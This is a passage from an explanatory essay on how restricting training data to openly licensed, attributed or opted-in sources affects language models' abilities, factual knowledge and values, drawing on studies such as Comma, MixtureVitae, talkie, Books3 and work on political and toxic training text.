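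Comma 2T would probably have done better with more distinct text. The team used Comma 1T's training mixture twice. That mixture included many smaller sources six times in the main stage and twice in a short final stage of high-quality text, so Comma 2T trained on them 16 times, including the same 127,000 or so news articles. Each additional pass teaches a model less, and heavy repetition can make it memorise wording. Comma 2T, trained on two trillion tokens instead of one, scored 7.4 points higher than Comma 1T on MMLU but only 1.8 points higher on HellaSwag, though the team also changed other training settings between the runs.

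Kandpal and colleagues include Qwen3 only as a reference point, because its much larger training budget prevents a fair comparison. But budget and licence are hard to separate, because a developer who accepts only openly licensed text can't find the 36 trillion tokens that Qwen3 was trained on. Qwen3 8B is also a small model from 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 are far more capable. The Comma results therefore don't show whether OpenAI's claim, which was about leading models, is true.

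### Exam knowledge and everyday situations

About a third of the text in Comma 1T's main training stage was research papers and their abstracts, and another 9% was from Wikipedia and related sites. These sources explicitly state many of the facts that exams test. Another 13% was code, and almost 20% was discussions on Stack Exchange and GitHub, many of them about programming. The code and programming discussions probably explain most of the model's lead over Llama 2 in coding.

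Writers usually take everyday knowledge for granted. A veterinary paper might report a dog's skin condition after a bath without mentioning that the wet dog will shake itself and soak the person drying it. People mention such things in blogs and how-to guides. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend most on this kind of writing, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. Recipes from Foodista, for example, made up only 0.012% of the training mixture.

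PIQA tests similar knowledge. One of its questions is how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. The answer is to squeeze the bottle, hold it against the yolk and stop squeezing. That method is unlikely to appear in a patent or a journal, but plenty of people have explained it online.

HellaSwag may exaggerate the weakness somewhat. Many of its questions come from how-to articles and video captions, so a model trained on web pages has an advantage in style as well as knowledge. Comma 2T also beat Llama 2 on CommonsenseQA, which suggests that some common sense can be learned from encyclopedias and forums. A dictionary won't describe what usually happens when someone tries to fold an umbrella in the wind, though it may be enough to work out where people keep their umbrellas.

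The advantage in exam knowledge also depends on which web pages the comparison uses. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens each, over ten times as much text as in Kandpal and colleagues' small-scale test. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb pages that a program had rated as educational, scored 48% on ARC-Challenge and 67% on HellaSwag. The model trained on the Comma dataset scored 36% and 53%. Their MMLU scores were close to chance. At all four model sizes tested, models trained on the Comma dataset or the English part of Common Corpus ranked below those trained on any curated corpus with mixed or unspecified licences.

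Few suitable pages about everyday life are openly licensed, so a developer restricted to open licences can't select for them. A developer who can use the whole web can select pages that teach school science without giving up pages about everyday life.

Requiring named authors would probably weaken the Comma models in coding, where they did best, because it would remove the forum discussions written under usernames.

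### MixtureVitae and practice questions

In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow the gap with a looser licence rule and a large amount of practice material. They divide their corpus of 211 billion tokens into three tiers by legal risk.

The first tier is openly licensed and public domain text, and text generated by permissively licensed language models. The second is mainly code from repositories that appear to have permissive licences, although individual files may be mislabelled. The third is government and other civic material. Some of it has no explicit licence, but the team argues that copying it would be fair use because governments publish it for the public and copying does little harm to any market.

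The team also checked web pages less strictly than Kandpal and colleagues had. Besides using lists of trusted sites, it searched for phrases such as "CC-BY-SA" and discarded pages with restrictive terms such as "all rights reserved", so a page could pass because of the licence on a single photograph.

The team also filtered out English Wikipedia articles about films, sporting events and living people, although Wikipedia's licence allowed their use. They did this so that models would memorise fewer facts about individuals who might object to errors. A model trained on this corpus would probably know less about living people than Comma does.

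Nguyen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens from the MixtureVitae dataset, repeating some of the text. It solved 53% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems. An identical model trained on the Comma dataset solved 6%, and those trained on web corpora solved 2% or 3%. On MBPP, a test of simple programming, the scores were 38% for MixtureVitae, 22% for Comma and close to zero for the web corpora. They also reported that MixtureVitae overtook the web corpus FineWeb-Edu on average across ten general benchmarks.

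Nezhurina and colleagues, some of whom also worked on MixtureVitae, later gave a less favourable account of its performance on the general benchmarks. Across 11 of them, MixtureVitae averaged 56% and FineWeb-Edu 57%. MixtureVitae had caught up almost entirely through its leads on MMLU (39% to 26%) and CommonsenseQA (49% to 21%). FineWeb-Edu led by 64% to 59% on the other nine, with a 12-point lead on HellaSwag. The model had evidently learned a lot about answering questions from the practice material, but not enough about everyday activities.

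Nguyen and colleagues tested how much each part of the corpus contributed by training smaller versions of the model on 100 billion tokens, leaving out one part at a time. The score on GSM8K fell from 47% to 41% without the web text, but to 3% without the instructions, reasoning exercises and mathematics.

The full corpus includes GSM8K's training problems. Using them is legitimate because they are separate from the test, and the team's results held up after it removed test questions that overlapped with the corpus. But FineWeb-Edu was not prepared with this test in mind. The score shows what a small model can learn from thousands of worked examples, and is weaker evidence of what it could learn from openly licensed human writing.

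### Can anyone attribute text that a model wrote?

Much of MixtureVitae's practice material was generated by other language models. Nguyen and colleagues accepted such text if the model had a permissive licence and generated the text from public domain or permissively licensed material. But a model's licence covers use of the model, not the text it was trained on. One of their sources used Phi-3, which Microsoft trained partly on filtered web pages and released under a permissive licence.

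This creates a loophole. Suppose a model learns a first-aid tip from a pseudonymous forum post and later repeats it in a practice question. The question comes from a known dataset with an open licence, so a developer who would have rejected the post can train on the tip. If the tip is wrong, nobody can trace it to the person who made it up.

Synthetic text can easily meet the location level if its makers record which model and instructions they used. Whether it can meet the licence level is unsettled, so Kandpal and colleagues tried to avoid synthetic text.

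A company could take an author's responsibility for whatever its model writes, much as a newspaper answers for an article that quotes an unnamed official. The newspaper's editor can find out who the official is and ask how they know, but a company usually can't identify the documents behind a particular sentence from its model. Unless somebody checks that sentence independently, it deserves less trust than an attributed report.

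Some kinds of model-written text are practical to check. A program can test whether code runs or a sum is correct, but a doctor would have to check a first-aid tip. A developer could therefore reasonably accept a model's arithmetic exercises without knowing where the model learned arithmetic.

Developers may not know how much synthetic text they have. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model whose makers did not want frontier models to write the replies in its training conversations. They audited the data and found frontier-model text in two places. An earlier stage of training had also used a Tamil translation of Alpaca, a public dataset generated with a commercial model. The translation carried a licence permitting commercial use, which the original's licence forbids. Both the licence label and the human-sounding text could have misled a developer who did not check the dataset's history.

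### A model whose sources stop in 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the cutoff because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States. The corpus resembles what a strict attribution rule might leave because publishers and courts produced most of it, though some of the newspaper articles were presumably unsigned.

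The team also trained a model on FineWeb with the same design and amount of computation as talkie. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and working with numbers. talkie did much worse on knowledge, partly because many questions concerned things that nobody knew in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from bad scans. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. Better scanning could recover that loss without changing the rule about sources. The team also suspects that old publications cover different subjects from the benchmarks, but it has not measured how much each cause contributes.

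talkie had seen no modern computer code, yet it solved a few programming problems after the researchers showed it examples. All its correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one, it reversed a simple cipher by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. A model can go slightly beyond its corpus in this way, but its web-trained twin did far better.

Modern facts also got past the date limit, so the 13-billion-parameter model learned some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues point out that such facts can enter through misdated documents, or through introductions and footnotes that later editors added to old books. Their program for finding anachronisms missed some. A developer enforcing an author rule would have the same trouble with a signed book that contains somebody else's unsigned notes.

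The team began post-training with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides to keep modern habits out. It then used Anthropic's Claude to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. After the grading stage, an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles. Talkie's pretraining corpus may have come almost entirely from before 1931, but a model trained on the modern web helped shape its behavior.

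Even on questions about the past, a model trained only on old text may know less than a modern one. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent earlier periods. When the test measured which answers a model assigned the highest probability, talkie did best in every category, helped by its familiarity with the style of the time. But in a separate set of scores, talkie's chat version got 22.6 on the knowledge questions, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98.2. The comparison isn't controlled, since Gemini had far more training. Still, a modern corpus contains many old books as well as what historians have written about them since.

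### Newer and larger models

No larger model trained only on the Common Pile seems to have followed Comma. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on about 170 billion tokens. It is the strongest model of its size in the paper's comparison of models trained on permissively licensed text, but it is weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Comma models.

Much larger projects have adopted looser rules. Apertus, from Swiss public institutions, is a family of models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The first version, released in September 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 30 times as many as in the filtered Common Pile. Its developers left out websites that bar AI crawlers and, according to Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) in *Apertus*, also removed those sites' pages from every earlier crawl back to 2013.

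*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version of the model, which still honours objections retroactively and excludes datasets with restrictive licences. But two filtered web collections supplied about two thirds of its text in the first two stages of the new training. Most web pages have no open licence, so Apertus tests the more lenient opt-out rule, not a rule that requires open licences.

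The two approaches can remove very different amounts of data. Xu and colleagues considered how to apply opt-outs to MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Excluding the sites known to have objected would remove about 2% of the collection, while keeping only the sites whose robots.txt files they had on record would remove about 96%.

Apertus 1.5 improves on its predecessor on nearly every benchmark, and the smaller model leads fully open models of its class on knowledge. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models, which are released with their training data, still trail models released without it. We can't use that gap to measure how much ability a model loses by respecting opt-outs, because the competing developers also have different budgets and methods.

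*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, whose developers trained it mostly on public collections of web pages and synthetic text. They also paid to license Genios, a German archive of newspapers and trade journals, which supplied 1.3% of the tokens in the first phase of training. Soofi S falls short of the stricter standard for open data only because the developers cannot redistribute this archive.

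## Which facts disappear when sources are removed?

The makers of Soofi S paid for a newspaper archive. A developer who can't afford one can still get much of what the newspapers reported, because other writers repeat it. A fact disappears from the corpus only if a rule excludes every document that states it. The loss therefore depends more on how many documents state each fact, and on what those documents have in common, than on how much text the rule removes.

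### How many documents a fact needs

Suppose *n* documents state a fact, and a rule admits each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that the rule excludes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the rule admits 5% of documents, a fact stated in only one document has a 95% chance of disappearing. That chance falls to 36% for a fact in 20 documents and to 0.6% for a fact in 100.

A fact can also stay in the corpus but become much rarer. A fact in 20 documents has a 38% chance of surviving in exactly one of them and a 26% chance of surviving in two or more. A fact in 10,000 documents is practically certain to survive, but in only about 500 of them.

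Rarity matters because models learn poorly from a few mentions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each trivia question, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of the questions right when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. On a similar set of questions, people who could read the background text did best on the rarest facts, so the rare facts were not simply harder.

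The team then deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. It did much worse than a model trained on the full corpus on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had only a few, the two models did about equally badly. Experiments on small models may therefore hide the loss of rare facts, because a small model wouldn't have learned those facts from the full corpus either.

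Today's models recall far more rare facts than BLOOM did, but how often a fact appears still affects recall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and accurate. Among 16 models of conventional design, model size and the number of published works on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in reference quality. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was the most accurate model at every level of popularity, while smaller Llama and Qwen models had a roughly twofold gap in accuracy between well-known and obscure subjects.

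Smith and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate how far a larger model could compensate for missing documents. On their quality scale from 0 to 1, scores were about 0.08 higher with ten times as many works on a topic, and about 0.22 higher with ten times as many parameters in a Llama model. At those rates, keeping one document in 20 would lower the score by about 0.10, which a model three times as large could make up. This estimate is crude because the study compared different topics and did not remove any documents. It also assumes that some documents survive, since a larger model can't memorise a fact that is missing from its corpus.

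Facts that survive in only one document may also make a model less reliable. In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that if a model's probabilities match how often things are true, it must produce falsehoods at least about as often as "monofacts", or facts that appear exactly once, occur in its training data. The result applies to arbitrary facts, such as a novel's publication date, which a model can't work out from anything else. But Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, found that models trained on a higher proportion of monofacts made more correct predictions about new materials and changes to DNA sequences.

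A strict rule could raise or lower that proportion, because it would remove most facts that appear once but also reduce many facts that appear more often to a single document.

### When every copy has the same defect

The formula assumes that the rule accepts or rejects each document independently of the others. That is a fair approximation for a football result, which news agencies, local papers and fans all report. It fails for a folk remedy that people discuss only under nicknames. A rule requiring named authors would reject every post about the remedy, so additional posts would not make it more likely to remain in the training data. The same is true of complaints about a government whose critics can't safely sign their names.

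The table compares two hypothetical rules that each admit 5% of documents overall. The first admits or rejects each document independently. The second admits no documents for 90% of facts and half the documents for the other 10%.

| Documents stating the fact | Facts lost, independent decisions | Facts lost, shared defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% |

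The 90% is invented, but for facts in more than one document, the simple formula underestimates the average loss whenever some facts have a higher share of admissible documents than others. This follows from Jensen's inequality. A developer who knows only that a rule keeps 5% of a corpus therefore can't calculate how many facts it keeps.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, show how much the effect of removing text depends on which text is removed. They took a small model trained on English, continued its training on Persian text, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts, with five possible answers to each question.

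| Persian text removed | Share of Persian tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Random sentences that mention none of the subjects or answers | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Sentences that mention both a fact's subject and its answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All sentences that mention a fact's subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |

Removing nearly 8% of the text at random did not lower the model's score, but removing a similar amount about particular subjects lowered it most of the way to 26.0%, the original English model's score before any training on Persian. The third row suggests that a model can learn some facts even when no sentence in its training text states them. Oji and colleagues think the model picked up connections from neighbouring sentences.

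The English text made up for few of the missing facts. The typical Persian-related subject, such as a historical figure, appeared 284 times in the model's English corpus, compared with about 196,000 times for a globally famous subject. When the model answered a question about a famous subject correctly in English, it also answered correctly in Persian 41.5% of the time. For Persian-related subjects the rate was 25.0%, no better than the English model's without any Persian training. The rate might be higher for a larger model or a language that shares an alphabet with English. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a model can give a fact in one language just because an admissible source states it in another.

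### Publishers that opt out

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested the effect of removing real publishers from a corpus. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every page whose site blocked at least one of about a dozen AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut 8% of the tokens. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full collection and one from the filtered version.

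The model trained on everything averaged 42.5 across ten general benchmarks, and the filtered model averaged 42.8. The filtered model's lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles that each have two possible answers. Without it, the unfiltered model leads by 41.4 to 41.1. Neither gap is large enough to mean much. Some of the benchmarks could hardly have detected a loss. For example, both models scored about 20 on CommonsenseQA, which is what guessing would give.

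Fan and colleagues did find that the filtered model was worse on parts of Pinocchio, a benchmark that sorts factual questions by type. It was worse at facts from tables and lists, and at spotting false claims that people had written to fool language models. They suggest that the missing scientific and medical sites had supplied many of the tables, and that training on newspapers helps a model reject false claims, but they did not test either explanation separately.

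Medicine was the only subject in which restoring sites that had opted out clearly helped. Researchers trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text, then on another 100 billion tokens with or without leading medical sites that had opted out. Including the medical sites raised the model's score on PubMedQA, a set of questions from biomedical papers, from 61.4 to 63.0. On a test of public health and scientific claims, the score rose from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding mathematics and science sites in place of the medical ones also raised the second score, by 1.1 points, so part of the medical gain may be chance.

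This medical loss might not occur under a rule requiring open licences, because such a rule can admit a website that an opt-out rule excludes. One of the excluded sites, BioMed Central, blocks crawlers but publishes its papers under open licences. Stack Exchange was also excluded.

Fan and colleagues also trained a third model after removing 1,158 news publishers from the data, whether or not they had opted out. This removed about another 4% of the tokens, but the model still averaged 42.6. It did no worse on Pinocchio's questions about political claims and facts that change over time, where newspapers would presumably matter most.

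### Why the news survived

Fan and colleagues attribute this mainly to republication. They searched the collection before and after filtering for documents that had a run of 50 words in common with *New York Times* pages, and the share fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. One surviving copy, on a personal website, was of an article about Google's quantum computing laboratory. The filter also removed Medical Xpress, a health news site that had carried an Associated Press report on the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan, but kept the newspaper *Hamodia*, which had published the same report.

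A stricter rule would block some of these routes. The owner of the personal website probably had no right to license the *Times* article, so a rule requiring a licence would exclude the copy as well as the original. A rule requiring a named author would also exclude the copy if the byline was missing. Other writers could still report the same facts in their own words, as journalists do with leaks, but their accounts would also have to meet the rule. Fan and colleagues' experiment therefore benefited from copies that stricter rules would often remove.

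Filtering also reduced the share of news articles in the text and increased the share of personal blogs. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) helps explain why. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Lawenda found that popular sites also opt out more often than others.

A rule requiring named authors would have roughly the opposite effect to publishers opting out, because it would keep signed newspaper articles and discard pseudonymous blogs. Other people have usually repeated a large newspaper's main stories, but there may be no other account of what a hobbyist learned and wrote on a blog. The good scores after publishers opted out are therefore weak evidence about how much a model would fail to learn under an author rule.

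The team also tried to measure what the models had learned from the *Times* itself, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on its articles. The unfiltered model got 28.9% right and the filtered one got 27.5%. Random guessing would get 25%. The difference between the models is 14 questions, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, got 91.7% right without seeing the articles. It had evidently learned the facts somewhere or could reason its way to the answers, so the test is weak evidence about facts that only the *Times* reported.

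### Books with few substitutes

*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) studied how individual sources affect large commercial models. It used Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that one person put online for training language models. About half of the 12,916 books in its sample were in Books3.

In a test called a name cloze, a model has to guess a name that has been removed from a passage. For each book, the researchers used up to 100 short passages that each contained only one name, and they did not tell the models the title. In a passage from *The Lightning Thief*, a children's novel, somebody pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the correct answer is "Grover". The best model averaged 16% correct, while people score about zero on similar tests.

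Simply comparing the models' scores for books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading if the collection happened to contain better-known books. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used year of publication as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a book is in the collection but does not otherwise affect the model's score. Books3 has many books from 2011 to 2014 and very few from after 2018, apparently because of when the pirate library behind it was most active. The researchers used the year to predict each book's chance of being in Books3, then measured how the models' scores changed with that prediction.

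A book's inclusion in Books3 raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 2.8 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 2.3. Because their average scores were low, these were relative increases of 23% and 21%. Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama model gained 1.0 to 1.3 points, or 7% to 9%. The smallest model, Llama 8B, showed no measurable gain, which fits the evidence that small models learn few rare details.

The effect was larger for less popular books. A model can learn about a famous novel from reviews, summaries and quotations, but may have only the full text for an obscure one. For the most popular books, being in Books3 appeared to lower the score, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling.

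The result holds only if publication year has no other effect. That is doubtful for recent books, since people have had less time to write about them, and some may have come out after a model's training text was collected. Jia and Nagaraj control for the number of reviews and ratings on the book site Goodreads and get similar estimates, but these controls can't fully remove the problem.

The copyright scholar Matthew Sag objects to calling the scores on this hidden-name test "performance". In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, he points out that earlier researchers had used the same test to detect memorisation. Filling in a hidden name is almost the same task as pretraining, so a model should do better on text it has already seen. Better scores don't show that Books3 makes a model better at translating, summarising or following instructions, and isolating the effect of Books3 more cleverly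 can't change what the test measures.

Sag is right about ability. The study is more useful as evidence about knowledge, although it probably exaggerates the loss of knowledge too. A model trained on a fan's summary may have learned who Grover is and still fail to recognise one sentence about his feet. But if nobody has summarised a book, a developer who excludes its text has no other way to teach the model what is in it.

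### What standard benchmarks can't see

Benchmark makers usually take the correct answers from sources they trust. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a question in its test of memorised knowledge only if Wikipedia supports the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) draws its 6,000 questions from "authoritative academic and industry sources". The best models at the time answered only 39% of these correctly, so a test can be very hard even when every answer has an attributable source.

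Facts in such sources also tend to appear in many other places. In Kandpal and colleagues' 2022 study, the trivia questions often concerned facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. If each of those documents had an independent 5% chance of being admitted, fewer than 1% of the facts would disappear completely. The model might recall the remaining facts less reliably, but its score would not show how many facts found in only one or two documents had disappeared.

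Benchmark makers sometimes remove the most informative questions for good reasons. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI had published. At one stage they dropped 809 of the remaining 2,664 questions because these relied on websites that had opted out of AI training. They explain that the answers to niche questions might be on very few sites. Dropping these questions avoids penalising developers for respecting publishers' wishes, but it makes the benchmark a poor way to measure what models fail to learn when developers respect those wishes.

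In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched text that ordinary quality filters throw away, looking for facts on which sources disagreed, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or August 27, 1910. They then asked 32 models for the answers. The strongest, Kimi K3, recalled at least one version for nearly 98% of the questions but gave both for only 52.4%. Models were more likely to give both when more documents supported the less common version. If a rule removed those documents, a model could state one version confidently and be unable to report that another exists.

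Even this benchmark misses knowledge that exists only in unattributed text. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if independent authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia, supported both answers. After that check, a human review and the removal of duplicates, 1,094 of 8,254 candidate questions remained. A true remedy that appeared only on anonymous forums would have failed the check, and would also fail a strict admissibility rule.

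People can judge answers about everyday life for themselves, so questions about it are easier to include in a benchmark. That is why HellaSwag could reveal a weakness in the Comma models that their exam scores did not. But most people can't tell from their own experience whether a particular plant soothes a burn or what happened inside a prison.

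## Does the choice of sources change a model's values?

Two encyclopedias can give the same date for a protest and still differ on whether the protesters were heroes or rioters. A model trained on one of them may pick up its attitude along with the date. "Values" here means what a model treats as good, normal or worth mentioning, whether or not it believes or wants anything. Researchers have to infer values from a model's output, so their results depend on what they ask it to do.

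Experiments with small models show that the choice of training text can change a model's values. It is less clear how much of that change remains after post-training. As in the tests of ability and factual knowledge, the researchers did not select text by whether it had a named author.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Baidu Baike, an online Chinese encyclopedia, would come close to meeting a strict attribution rule. Its editors must register under their real names, and every edit is reviewed before it appears. On sensitive subjects such as national leaders and the military, editors may cite only government outlets such as the news agency Xinhua. Chinese Wikipedia lets people edit anonymously and publishes their changes at once, but the Chinese government blocks it. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared what a program learned from each encyclopedia.

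Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, a technique older than today's language models that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists, so researchers can measure whether "democracy" is closer to "stability" or to "chaos". Yang and Roberts compared groups of related words with terms typical of Communist Party propaganda, and separately with a general dictionary of positive and negative words.

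In the table, a negative number means the embeddings from Baidu Baike were less favourable to a topic than those from Wikipedia. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Topic | Measured with propaganda terms | Measured with general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
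| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |

The 0.06 and 0.09 could easily be due to chance. Embeddings from the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, differed from Wikipedia's in much the same way as Baidu Baike's did.

The two measures gave different results for dissidents, perhaps because Baidu Baike contains so little about them. Yang and Roberts looked up 18 people whom the Party denounces and found that 12 had more links from pages on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, although Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries. Baidu Baike has no page on the June Fourth Incident, the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. When the researchers tried to create one, the site returned an error.

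Yang and Roberts then tested whether the embeddings affected a later task by training programs to label news headlines as positive or negative. They used the same labelled examples each time and changed only the embeddings. Overall accuracy differed by about one percentage point at most, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown almost no difference. But in all three types of program, the Baidu Baike embeddings led to more negative labels for headlines about freedom and more positive ones for headlines about people the Party admires. One headline was about Taiwan's president hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. Human readers labelled it positive, and so did one program with Wikipedia's embeddings, but the same program labelled it negative with Baidu Baike's.

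Headlines about surveillance showed no clear difference, so an association in the embeddings did not always affect the later task. Yang and Roberts could not separate censorship from the other differences between the encyclopedias. Requiring real names might have a much smaller effect in a country where editors don't fear the government. Modern language models also represent a word differently depending on the text around it, so we can infer little about those models from the sizes of these differences.

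### Political text in training data

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) used methods closer to modern ones, though their main experiments were on RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are tiny by today's standards. They trained these models further on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news outlets or Reddit. They then measured the models' values with the political compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that gives an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10.

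The models generally moved in the direction of the new text, but usually not far. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Training on more partisan text for longer did not push the model to either extreme.

Requiring attributable authors would exclude most of the Reddit text, which had the larger effect on social values. The result may not apply to other models or questions, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that critics find some of the questionnaire's statements vague.

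They also used versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. Versions trained on left-wing text were better at detecting hate speech against Black people, while the version trained on right-wing news was better at detecting it against Christians. The gaps were only about one or two percentage points. Models were also worse at detecting misinformation from outlets that shared the political leaning of their training text.

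In a more recent study, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort samples from six training datasets into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents. Four of the six datasets come from the training stages of OLMo 3, a more recent model in the Allen Institute's OLMo family.

| Dataset | Use in training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
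|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Dolci-Instruct-SFT | Post-training on example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci-Instruct-DPO | Post-training on better and worse answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

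The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. The post-training data contains less political text, but that text is more one-sided.

Ceron and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting guides, then compared the answers with the positions that documents in the training data took on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. But the four pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own. The 0.88 correlation is therefore not strong evidence that the data shaped the answers, and Ceron and colleagues themselves say that it does not establish a cause.

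The datasets are similar, which suggests that replacing one large web collection with another would not change a model's politics much. Ceron and colleagues did not examine a corpus of patents, research papers and court decisions, which is much less like the web. Such a corpus might have a different political slant, or so little political text that post-training would largely determine the model's answers to political questions.

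### Why toxic text might help

4chan, the source of the anonymous proof about anime episodes, contains a great deal of abuse, which an author rule would exclude too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that leaving out the abuse can make a model's toxicity harder to reduce later.

The researchers trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and added different amounts of 4chan text while keeping the amount of C4 the same. They then had the models continue thousands of passages and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automated tool that rates the toxicity of text. The table compares models trained with and without 4chan text on one of two sets of passages. Lower scores are better.

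| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Steering means changing some of the numbers inside a model while it writes, to make its output less toxic. Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the other model. But weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the other model, and did less damage to the model's general ability to predict text.

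Li and colleagues base their explanation on the idea that a model has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions, so the directions for some concepts overlap. If the corpus contains little toxic text, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with those for unrelated concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity then disturbs those concepts too. With more toxic text, the model can learn a more distinct direction for toxicity, so the same push has fewer side effects.

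They tested this idea in a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. As they added examples of a rare pattern, its direction overlapped less with the others. They also trained simple classifiers to recognise toxicity from the larger models' internal activity. These classifiers were slightly more accurate on average when the models' training data included 4chan text, and a few parts of the model became especially good at separating toxic from harmless passages. These results fit the explanation, but they don't show that reduced overlap caused all of the improvement.

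The benefit shrank when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the data, and strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Adding 4chan text improved the results of training on example conversations, a common form of post-training, by less than two points. The models were small, and toxicity may be easier to isolate than a value such as fairness.

The experiment is evidence against removing every example of abuse, but it doesn't show that the examples must come from anonymous sources. A developer who uses only attributable sources might find some in court records or signed research on harassment. Li and colleagues did not test whether those would work as well.

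### What filters remove along with offensive text

Developers already exclude text for reasons other than its source. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters for offensive content on sentences from 102,727 English web documents to see whether the filters flagged some groups of people more often than others. Such a difference would affect how normal or visible those groups appeared in a corpus.

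A list of sexual words that developers had used to filter C4 produced the clearest differences. It flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men.

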